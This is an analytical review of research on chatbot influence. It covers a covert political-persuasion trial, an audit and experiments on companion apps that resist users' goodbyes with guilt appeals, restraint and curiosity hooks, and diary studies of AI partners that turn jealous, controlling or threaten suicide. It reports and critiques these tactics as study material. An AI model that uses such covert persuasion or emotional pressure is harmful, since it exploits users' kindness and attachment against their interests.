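This study leaves open whether attachment to a chatbot gives it political influence. Velez and colleagues designed the first four weeks to build familiarity and trust, but average trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They did not try to make participants fond of the assistant or measure whether anyone would miss it.

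The trial didn't isolate the effect of familiarity either, because no group received the same stealth arguments from an unfamiliar assistant. The open argument came from a chatbot in the final survey, so its much larger effect did not come from the 12 weeks people had spent with the assistant. In an experiment before the launch, single conversations with the assistant's two underlying models had already moved the opinions of people recruited online by 0.56 and 0.82 SD.

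The closest thing to a test of susceptibility is a comparison between participants who trusted the assistant before the stealth campaign and those who did not. The campaign moved the trusting group by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.38), and its implied margin of error is roughly ±0.09 SD. Trust might therefore have made no difference, or it might have made the campaign several times as effective. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so even a clear difference could have come from other traits of trusting people.

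### Why one conversation had ten times the effect

One obvious explanation is that many people never encountered the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks it had reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which increased exposure.

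Even when the assistant mentioned the topic, it did not always argue its assigned side. Only about half of the stealth group had at least one conversation in which it did. Taking this into account, Velez and colleagues estimate that the campaign moved the people it reached by 0.068 SD. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the overall effect, if the people the assistant missed would have responded in the same way. But 0.068 SD is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so limited exposure explains some of the gap between the two, but not most of it.

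The stealth messages were also weak. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, so people had to think about the arguments and respond to them, whereas in the stealth conversations they could ignore a passing remark and carry on with what they had come to do.

Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a stealth mention could have been weeks old by the time of measurement. Such effects can fade quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of one AI conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at a later follow-up. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.05, close to the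 stealth campaign's effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

Their own pilot suggests that the effect can fade more slowly. During the third week, before the campaign on basic income, the assistant covertly argued in favor of social media to some participants, while others got a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media, so the assistant did not have to wait for the topic to come up. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD and were still 0.10 SD apart three weeks later, but after nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. Covert persuasion can evidently work when the topic is certain to come up.

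Repeating the argument did not seem to help. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the campaign moved both about equally. Two brief remarks may be too similar to one for a difference to show. Still, the result does not fit well with the assumption that influence grows in proportion to the hours a person spends with a chatbot.

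### Exposure and susceptibility

The stealth trial's overall result cannot separate exposure (how often an argument reaches people) from susceptibility (how far it moves them), because it is the product of the two. The assistant got its argument across to about half of the group and moved those people by about 0.07 SD, so the group average was about 0.034 SD.

A company that looked only at its users' opinions could not tell whether attachment had made them more susceptible to the assistant or had increased the number it reached. If attachment doubled susceptibility but left exposure unchanged, the assistant would move the half of users it reached by 0.14 SD, and the average effect would be 0.07 SD. The average would also be 0.07 SD if attachment had no effect on susceptibility but made users talk to the assistant so much that it eventually reached all of them.

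Politics rarely comes up unless somebody raises it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, only weeks before the midterms. A companion chatbot trying to influence how a user treats a partner or spends an evening would have many more chances, because users talk about these things all the time. The lack of opportunities that limited the stealth campaign is therefore much less of an obstacle for personal advice, and the political result is a poor guide to how much influence such advice could have.

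A chatbot can also create opportunities to persuade by raising a subject more often, but users may notice. Although the assistant in the stealth group was instructed to show restraint, people in that group were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages during the campaign or trust the assistant less. Attachment might make users more tolerant of such attempts, because they would lose more by leaving, but it might also make the discovery feel like a betrayal. A trial of a general assistant cannot show which reaction would be more common among people who love their chatbot.

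### A trial that would join the two designs

To test susceptibility directly, researchers would have to control both the bond, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues did, and the message. They would randomly assign participants to a warm chatbot or an ordinary one for at least a month, then measure attachment. Next, some participants would receive an argument on a subject they had not discussed before, and the rest would receive none. Everyone who received the argument would see it once, in the same words, so that exposure was equal and a sycophantic model could not soften the message.

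The researchers should also vary which chatbot makes the argument, so that half of those who receive it hear it from their own chatbot and half from one they have never used. If attachment to a particular chatbot increases its influence, people with warm chatbots should change their views more than people with ordinary ones when their own chatbot makes the argument, but not when an unfamiliar one does. If they change their views more in both cases, the month with a warm chatbot has probably made them more receptive to AI in general. The researchers would repeat the measurements some weeks later and include a real decision, such as whether to donate part of a bonus.

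To measure exposure as well, the researchers could add two groups, one using a warm chatbot and the other an ordinary one, in which the chatbot raises the subject only when the conversation offers a natural opening. They could then count how many more openings occurred with the warm chatbot.

The main difficulty is that a month of warmth produces little attachment. The warm and cold settings differed by only 6 points in separation distress. Even if a 50-point difference on that scale made people 0.4 SD more responsive to an argument, which would be a very large effect, a 6-point difference would add only about 0.05 SD. Researchers would need roughly 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. They could reduce this number by measuring each person's opinion several times beforehand, as Velez and colleagues did. That seems to have removed about three-quarters of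 the random variation in their results, but the same reduction here would still leave a requirement of about 12,500 people, six times as many as took part in the month-long trial.

A cheaper approach would be to recruit people already attached to a companion and randomly assign only the messenger. Half would get a harmless suggestion from their own companion, and half would get the same words from an unfamiliar chatbot with access to the same memories. About 200 people would be enough to detect a companion advantage of 0.4 SD. Some of that advantage might come from familiarity, so the researchers would need a similar comparison among long-standing users who are not attached. A company that runs a companion app could run this experiment in days. Outside researchers would probably need its cooperation, since the company controls what the companion writes.

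## What companion apps say when users try to leave

The month-long trials used chatbots that researchers had built or modified. Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp instead studied how commercial companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They audited the replies of six apps, then ran three experiments with about 3,460 people to test whether such replies keep people talking.

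A fair number of people say goodbye to an app before they leave. The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" ("got to go"). They found at least one in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from a dataset on loneliness, and 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates today's language models. They later write that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye, but only the Cleverbot figure is that high, and it counts conversations rather than users.

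Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the search covered every message, so longer conversations had more chances to include one of the expressions. If the rest is real, the most engaged users are also the most likely to warn the company that they are about to leave.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

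In the audit, GPT-4o rather than a person played the user in conversations with real companion apps. After it had exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They repeated this 200 times in each app, with a new profile or a fresh conversation every time.

Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The table uses plainer names for some of them, with "curiosity hook" replacing the researchers' "fear of missing out" and "guilt appeal" replacing "emotional neglect." Most of the examples appear in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), and the example of an ignored goodbye comes from a blog post by the company msg global. The counts cover the five apps that used any of the tactics.

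| Tactic | Example | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about leaving early | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Guilt appeal | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressing question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Curiosity hook | The companion mentions a selfie it took today and offers to show it | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going" | 50 |
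| Ignored goodbye | The companion asks about the user's favourite bubble tea flavour | 12 |

These counts add up to 401 because some replies used more than one tactic. There were 374 manipulative replies: 118 from PolyBuzz (59%), 114 from Talkie (57%), 62 from Replika (31%), 53 from Character.AI (26.5%) and 27 from Chai (13.5%). The study's headline average of 37.4% is 374 divided by the 1,000 attempts on these five apps. It leaves out Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts and would lower the average to 31.2%. Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts. None of these averages describes the typical user's experience, because each app counts equally however many people use it.

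The average also depends on what counts as manipulation. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on how to label the replies, but they had devised the labels themselves, and other people might not object to "You're leaving already?", which friends often say to each other. If that whole category were dropped, between 246 and 273 replies would still contain another tactic, so about a quarter of goodbyes would meet with some form of pressure.

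Later tests of AI models use different definitions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) counts cliffhangers and making users feel guilty for being away, but also phrases such as "I'm always here for you". *INTIMA* (2025) counts any strategy to keep the user engaged beyond answering the question or clarifying what was meant. An audit using either definition would probably report higher rates for the same apps.

Four exchanges with a new profile are far too few for a bond to form, so a companion that tells such a user it exists solely for them is treating a stranger as though they were attached. The audit shows that this is common, at least with the characters and accounts the researchers tried. It can't show whether the apps put more pressure on users who are attached.

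### An experiment with scripted goodbyes

To measure how the replies affect people, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then notified them that the required time was over and had them send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

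| Jessie's reply | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Guilt appeal | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Pressing question | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |

Every tactic tested kept people chatting longer than a friendly goodbye did, on all three measures. Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test ignoring the user's goodbye.

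The researchers summarise the largest effect as "up to 14x". People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the curiosity hook and 0.23 after a friendly goodbye, which is a ratio of almost 16, and rounding in the averages can't explain the difference. The 14 seems to describe the increase, because the hook added 3.37 messages, or 14.7 times 0.23. The same reading explains the paper's other two figures, six times more words and five times longer in the chat, because the plain ratios are about seven and six. The blog post by msg global confuses words with messages when it says that people sent 14 times more words.

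A small increase can produce a large multiple when the starting figure is close to zero. The curiosity hook kept people for an average of 82 extra seconds, and the guilt appeal for 26. Individual times also varied widely. After the guilt appeal, the standard deviation of the time spent was 91 seconds, more than twice the average time, so most people must have left quickly while a few stayed for minutes.

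The comparison with a friendly goodbye probably also makes the tactics look more effective than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, whereas in the curiosity hook Jessie said there was one more thing to say, and anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back. People's messages after the hook averaged fewer than five words, against about ten after the other tactics, which fits answers such as "Sure what is it?". The researchers would have needed a reply that left the conversation open without emotional pull, such as a practical question about something the user had said earlier, to isolate the effect of manipulation. The experiment shows that these replies prolong conversations, but any reply that invites an answer might have produced some of the effect.

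### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or keen to continue they had felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. For each feeling, they multiplied how much the tactic raised it by how much longer people stayed if they felt it more strongly.

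Curiosity partly explained the curiosity hook's effect on how many messages and words people sent and how long they stayed in the chat. Anger partly explained every tactic's effect on messages and words but none of the effect on time, which would fit people sending a quick protest and then leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, so people did not seem to stay because they were having fun.

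Feeling guilty did not explain why people stayed longer, even when the companion, Jessie, replied with a guilt appeal. That reply still quadrupled the number of messages, so a guilt appeal can evidently keep people chatting for reasons other than guilt. The appeal also made people less curious about what Jessie would say next, which if anything shortened their stay.

Some people may have kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, 50 for each tactic. In these, 43% of people answered politely and only 15% reacted negatively. After the guilt appeal, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and 2% seemed curious. One participant reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Three-quarters of the 250 repeated that they wanted to go.

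The questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the mediation analysis could not detect its effect. Judging by what people wrote, more of them stayed in the conversation out of politeness than out of anger, although the researchers mention only curiosity and anger in their summary. This matters for companion apps because people can be polite to a chatbot without feeling any bond with it, just as they might say a second goodbye to a shop assistant.

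The mediation results are also weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings. Participants also rated their feelings only after they finished chatting, so someone who stayed to argue with Jessie might remember being angrier than they were.

Even curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the curiosity hook's effect. In the first experiment, the hook added 82 seconds and more than three messages. In the second, described below, the analysis attributed only about six or seven extra seconds and 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages to curiosity. People may have been unable to report their curiosity accurately, or many may have answered because Jessie seemed to be waiting.

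### Five minutes or fifteen

The second experiment tested whether the curiosity hook works better after a longer conversation. A representative sample of 1,160 Americans chatted with Jessie for either five or 15 minutes, then received the hook or a neutral farewell. The hook prolonged the conversation about equally in both cases, with no sign of a difference in time spent (p = 0.978).

This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of conversation length. If people varied as much as in the first experiment, the margin of error on the difference was about 18 seconds either way, roughly a fifth of the hook's effect. A small advantage for the longer chat is still possible.

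The two groups differed by only ten minutes of conversation, hardly enough to make anyone attached to Jessie. The experiment shows that pressure works on people who aren't attached, but not whether it works better on people who are. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work after just five minutes and that nobody should feel immune.

The researchers also tested appeals to curiosity, which should depend least on a bond because even a stranger can make someone curious. They had expected guilt to play little part in a single short conversation, since people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to. They found no guilt effect among paid participants who had no bond with the chatbot, but this is almost no evidence against De Freitas's later prediction that guilt appeals hold attached users longer.

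### What the tactics could cost a company

A reply that keeps a user chatting a little longer could still lose the company a customer. In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app called Companiona and read a two-line exchange in which a user said goodbye and the chatbot answered. They then rated the company on scales from 0 to 100.

People's intention to quit the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot tried to restrain them, 70 after a guilt appeal and 60 after a pressing question. A complaint about leaving early (48) and a curiosity hook (43) made no significant difference. The intention to warn others about the app followed the same pattern. People were also more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued after restraint or a guilt appeal, but not after the other tactics.

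Some participants in the first experiment had reacted like this without being asked. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called Jessie "clingy" and "possessive". This looks like reactance and suggests that guilt is a risky way to retain people who have no bond with the chatbot.

The curiosity hook looks like the best tactic for a company, because it held people longest and did the least damage to the company's reputation. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that companies should consider dropping the tactics altogether, or perhaps using only some of them. A company that wanted to keep some could use the results to choose which ones.

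In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when it takes the form of a curiosity hook. The third experiment only partly supports this. Participants rated every tactic, including the hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed that the hook was a trick but not minded much. Reading an exchange and answering questions about manipulation may also make people more alert to it than they would be during a chat.

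According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this. The announcement gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much this awareness protects users.

The ratings of intention to quit call for more caution than the measured delays because participants had never used Companiona and had nothing to lose by leaving it. Attached users might tolerate a guilt appeal or even take it as a sign of affection. If so, the backlash that should discourage companies would be weakest among the most exposed users.

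### From paid strangers to people who use the apps

People in the first experiment said goodbye because the software told them to, and it filled in the words for them. We can't tell how many wanted to go, so the extra time they stayed doesn't measure how far Jessie overcame a wish to leave. Users with a bus to catch might ignore Jessie's attempt to keep them, and those who say goodbye half-heartedly might be easier to keep.

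Payment could have distorted the results in either direction. Participants earned $3 for the session and did not know that extra minutes would bring a small bonus, so any extra time would have seemed unpaid. But people who do online studies for money are used to following instructions, and some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the task. The ten-minute limit matters less because, although it cut off the longest conversations, even participants who saw the curiosity hook stayed for under two minutes on average.

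If real users responded as the participants did, the mix of replies in the five apps would, by a rough calculation, add about 15 seconds to the average goodbye. Someone who said goodbye every day would spend about an hour and a half longer in the app over a year, assuming the tactics never wore off. That is little time for one person, but the total could be valuable to a company that shows advertisements to millions of users. The experiments didn't test whether people came back the next day, paid for anything or changed their minds about anything.

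No independent team appears to have repeated the audit or the experiments. The closest work tests other aspects of companion behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as companions to simulated users, looking for 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech to manipulation and control. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% when the model answered once to 28.1% when it answered seven times. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations with a harmful reply, the first came after the opening turn.

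An audit that stops after a few messages may therefore miss a lot. But the rise doesn't show that models become more manipulative as a relationship develops, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, and Liao and colleagues told the simulated users to push for harmful behaviour.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which compares how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users, notes that audits with fixed prompts also can't detect replies that change over time or with the kind of person who is writing. In its exploratory comparisons, Replika gave more advice to users who had bonded with it. De Freitas and colleagues started afresh for every goodbye, so they would have missed any similar difference in how the apps handle farewells. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) found that pressure does occur in long relationships, based on the diaries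 of 16 people with AI partners, but neither that study nor the one by De Freitas and colleagues compares new users with attached ones.

### Whether companies intend the pressure

The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such replies, training for engagement produced them, or they emerged in some other way.

Some of the replies may reflect how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters there. Someone who writes a jealous character presumably wants it to object when the user leaves, and grabbing the user's arm is normal in that kind of role-play. This explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion and still used a tactic in 31% of its replies to newly created profiles.

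Language models can also behave this way without instructions from a company. Liao and colleagues gave the models only a description of the character and the conversation so far, with nothing about retaining users, and some still became manipulative or controlling under pressure from the simulated user. The rate of harmful conversations, averaged over the four conversation lengths, ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Even a company that never planned any manipulation chooses which model to use and whether to test how it responds when users try to leave.

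The mix of tactics is weak evidence that companies had not carefully tuned their apps' farewells to keep people talking. The curiosity hook was by far the most effective reply in the experiment, but the apps used it in only about 6% of goodbyes, less often than the guilt appeal.

The apps' revenue models don't clearly explain their rates of manipulation either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, which gives their companies a direct reason to want longer sessions. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had the lowest of the five apps that manipulated users. Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies, is a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing and was the only app without paid extras. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to show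 which difference was responsible.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, had denied any such motive before the audit. She told Fortune (2023) that Replika did not try to maximise engagement because it earned its money from subscriptions, and that it tried to nudge users towards going out and meeting people. The audit's 31% figure is hard to reconcile with that aim, but it is compatible with her denial of the motive, because the replies could have arisen without anyone intending them. Subscriptions still give a company some interest in engagement, because people tend to cancel what they no longer use.

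Rödder (2026), in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, interviewed Kuyda again in October 2025, after the study appeared. By then Kuyda was an adviser to Replika, no longer its chief executive. The interview doesn't mention farewells, so it doesn't respond to the study's findings. Kuyda accepted that the founders of companion apps are responsible for the risks, but wanted the industry to develop standards with researchers instead of having lawmakers impose them.

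Kuyda also said that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romantic relationships. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas had earlier put the share at about half. The share affects how worrying the audit is, because a plea not to leave may mean much more to someone who regards the companion as a partner than to someone trying out an app.

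## What users' diaries and chat logs show about pressure inside long relationships

Participants in the farewell experiments had talked with a chatbot for at most 15 minutes. In a September 2026 study, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated a chatbot when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts, mostly in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Nine of the relationships had lasted at least six months, and ten were ongoing. Six participants had dated a general assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek rather than a companion app.

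### Closeness, neediness and threats

Chen and Hiniker sort the AI partners' behaviour into three groups. One group, "manufacturing intimacy", covers speeding up the relationship, constantly validating the user and claiming to be real. A woman who used Claude and Gemini read an essay her AI had written on a topic they had been discussing. It ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, the AI asked whether she would be willing, and they became a couple.

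Another woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to avoid getting hurt, and she began to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. Her account comes close to showing that a bond increases influence, but we can't tell from it whether the bond or the flattery led to the change.

"Fostering co-dependency" means making the user feel needed and responsible. When a woman declared her love to her companion one morning, it repeatedly asked whether she really loved it or was only there because it met some need of hers. "I kept swearing," she said, but it would not accept her answer. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Chen and Hiniker also include much milder examples in this group, such as the habit of ending each reply with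 a question, and a companion that told an anxious student "you have me" but also encouraged her to go out and talk to people.

"Violating relational boundaries" covers jealousy, unwanted sexual advances and arguments that the companion started. When a woman mentioned her boyfriend to her Character.AI companion, it asked why she had another man. It sent notifications to her phone when she travelled to the boyfriend's city, asking why she was with a person and not with it. In the most serious case, also on Character.AI, the companion called a woman an idiot, told her to change her dress before a party, and wrote "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself" when she wanted to break up.

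### Reassuring, hiding and leaving

Many participants gave in to the neediness, at least in the conversation. The woman whose companion doubted her love kept reassuring it. She came to think it might need company more than she did, since time passed for it only when she wrote. The man who was tired of studying dropped the subject and asked ChatGPT what was worrying it. A student who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

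This is the best evidence so far that guilt can work as leverage in a long relationship. In the experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), guilt did not explain why strangers kept chatting, whereas Chen and Hiniker report that their participants felt obliged to look after their companions. Some forum users express similar feelings. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes a Reddit post from about 2022 by a Replika user who had wondered what would happen to the companion if their conversations ended. The user knew it was a program but still wanted to be "sure she's ok". Some of the Reddit users studied in *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) also asked whether their bots got lonely when nobody talked to them.

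The woman whose companion chatbot acted jealous started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend", and the chatbot reacted a little better. As far as the study reports, though, she did not treat her boyfriend any differently, and she went to his city. The pressure changed what she told the chatbot, a small concession compared with seeing less of him. This fits the idea that guilt and fear make people comply without convincing them.

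That relationship ended despite the suicide threat, which frightened the woman so much that she is now scared to try another one with an AI. One man did go back to a companion app, Kindroid, after wanting to leave, but he said it was because the characters' moving faces looked so lifelike. Returning to an app therefore does not always mean that pressure worked.

The study did not include new users, though, and someone who comforts an AI partner after two years might have done so on the first day, as some polite strangers did in the farewell experiments. People who dislike neediness may also leave within a week, in which case the interviews would over-represent those who respond to it.

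### How this differs from a hidden cancel button

A "deceptive pattern" or "dark pattern" is an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding the button that cancels a subscription. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product at the user's expense. They include "confirmshaming", a practice older than chatbots in which the wording of a website's "no" option implies that refusing is a disappointment.

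Ordinary deceptive design mostly relies on inattention or mental shortcuts, so it can catch a first-time visitor but loses much of its power once the visitor finds the button. A chatbot's plea for reassurance relies on the user's kindness, so users can notice that it is odd and still respond, as some participants did. It should also work best on people who care about the chatbot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) had already suggested that patterns which exploit the norms of personal relationships may be the most effective, but neither paper tests this.

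"Relational pressure" describes some of these cases better than "deception." A companion that says it is lonely deceives only a user who believes it. Several participants knew that their partner was software, but the relationship still moved them.

Such pressure is also hard to spot because it looks like ordinary conversation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot replies, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play and invasions of privacy, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. A minority recognised some replies as manipulative but still accepted or even preferred them, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

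### Counting pressure in screenshots and reviews

A sample of sixteen people can show that something happens but not how often. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users posted to Replika's main Reddit forum between 2017 and March 2023, many of them screenshots of conversations. GPT-4o labelled most of the excerpts, and the study counted 639 cases of control, such as Replika telling a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me". It also counted 365 cases of manipulation, which included jealousy and emotional blackmail but also requests for virtual gifts.

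Together these make up nearly 10% of the harmful cases but less than 3% of all the excerpts. Even that may be a little high, because GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more often than people would have. Human coders found harm of any kind in 23% of a random sample of 2,000, while GPT-4o found it in 29% of the full collection.

Chang and colleagues sorted 3,292 Reddit posts by people who described a romance with an AI and placed 665 (20%) under "risky and undesired bot behavior". Some of these posts describe bots that expressed guilt or suicidal feelings, shamed the user, or became intensely attached after a short absence. But the category also includes forgotten names, nonsensical answers and unwanted sex scenes, so the share that involves relational pressure must be smaller than 20%. Chang and colleagues don't report that share.

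Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, found 800 complaints of sexual harassment among 35,105 negative app reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023, or 2.3%. In 177 of these, the reviewer described advances that persisted, often after a clear refusal. Chen and Hiniker class this kind of behaviour as a boundary violation, although ignoring a refusal doesn't depend on a bond the way guilt does.

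In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used more recent material: 13,984 reviews of five companion apps from April 2025 to April 2026. For each behaviour, they read only the 20 reviews that most closely matched its description. This method can confirm that users complain about a behaviour, but no count could exceed 20, however common the behaviour was.

These percentages don't estimate a user's chance of meeting such pressure, because people post what is striking, and some of them provoke it. In one popular challenge on the Replika forum, users gave the chatbot virtual weapons to see what it would do. But someone who takes jealousy as proof of love has no reason to complain about it, so the users on whom pressure works best may be missing from posts and reviews. Chen and Hiniker's study has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they approached some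 people who had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

*Me and My Bot* (2026) points out that Chang and colleagues kept only posts in which users disclosed a romance, so their data can't show how much of the talk in these communities is about users' own relationships. Much of the evidence is also old. Replika ran on models descended from GPT-2 for part of the period that the earlier studies cover, so their counts are weak evidence about the companions of late 2026.

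Complete chat histories from a random sample of users would solve most of these problems, but researchers rarely get them, and those who do may be studying something else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used chat histories, but to measure self-disclosure it extracted only the users' messages, leaving out the chatbot's replies, where any pressure would be. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University has turned to court documents and simulated conversations because real chats are private. Court documents can contain long exchanges, but only from cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue.

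### Persona, training or design

Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their interviews and excerpts can't establish that, and neither could the farewell audit. Knox and colleagues hypothesize several causes of clingy and jealous companions, including training for engagement, jealous characters in the fiction and forum posts that models learn from, and users who pick controlling characters.

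The user's choice of character matters in some cases. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, modelling it on a mentally ill character from a book. The woman who chose the character didn't know the book and thought he seemed like a gentleman, so she didn't knowingly choose that trait. A Reddit user in the study by Chang and colleagues asked why a character wouldn't let the user's own character leave his house, and wondered whether it was because they had listed "possessive" among his traits.

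Some users want such characters. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million user-made characters and found toxic relationships among the themes. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of 2,468 character descriptions, found that users set up intimate role-play such as a romance between enemies.

The persona a user chooses doesn't explain everything, though. Some reviewers quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues had set Replika to be a friend or a brother, and it still made advances. A user's messages can also affect the replies, whatever persona they chose. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users and found that it often encouraged emotional exclusivity, with lines such as "You don't need anyone else". But the rate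 of harmful replies varied with the kind of user, and scenarios written for a user with an anxiety disorder produced none.

The best-known sign that models can pick up possessiveness from training is a February 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to the journalist Kevin Roose that he did not love his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Bing was a search product, and it is hard to see what Microsoft could have gained from this. Tests by Liao and colleagues also suggest this can happen, since some models became controlling without any instruction to retain users.

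At least one company seems to have designed its companion to be jealous and dependent. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that xAI's own instructions described Ani, an animated girlfriend in the Grok app, as "codependent". A personal blog published what appears to be a leaked copy of the instructions as *xAI Ani System Prompt*. This copy tells the model to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration, so an Ani that acts resentful when a user spends a night out with friends would be behaving as instructed.

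Replika's history also suggests that product decisions affect how often users complain of harassment. These complaints surged around September 2022, when the company let avatars send selfies. They peaked in December at just under 3% of that month's reviews, then fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Press coverage in those months may have affected what people wrote, so the timing is only suggestive.

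These causes can combine. Eugenia Kuyda said in 2021 that the company had further trained Replika's model on user feedback. If lonely users had rewarded clingy messages, that training would have produced more of them. Some users held a cruder version of this theory, that "toxic users" had trained "toxicbots". Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues disagreed over whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

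A company could test what causes the jealousy more directly by replaying the same long conversations with the character description removed, then with its own instructions removed, and then with a different underlying model. If the jealousy disappeared when the character description was removed, the persona probably caused it. Outside researchers can try this with characters they write themselves, but they usually can't see or switch off the instructions a company adds.

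## Purchases, subscriptions and sponsored advice

Companies sold things through friendship long before chatbots existed. At a home party, such as a Tupperware party, a host invites friends to look at a company's products in the hope that they will buy some. Frenzen and Davis (1990), in *Purchasing Behavior in Embedded Markets*, found that guests were more likely to buy if they had a stronger tie to the host, who counts as the seller here, or if they owed the host something.

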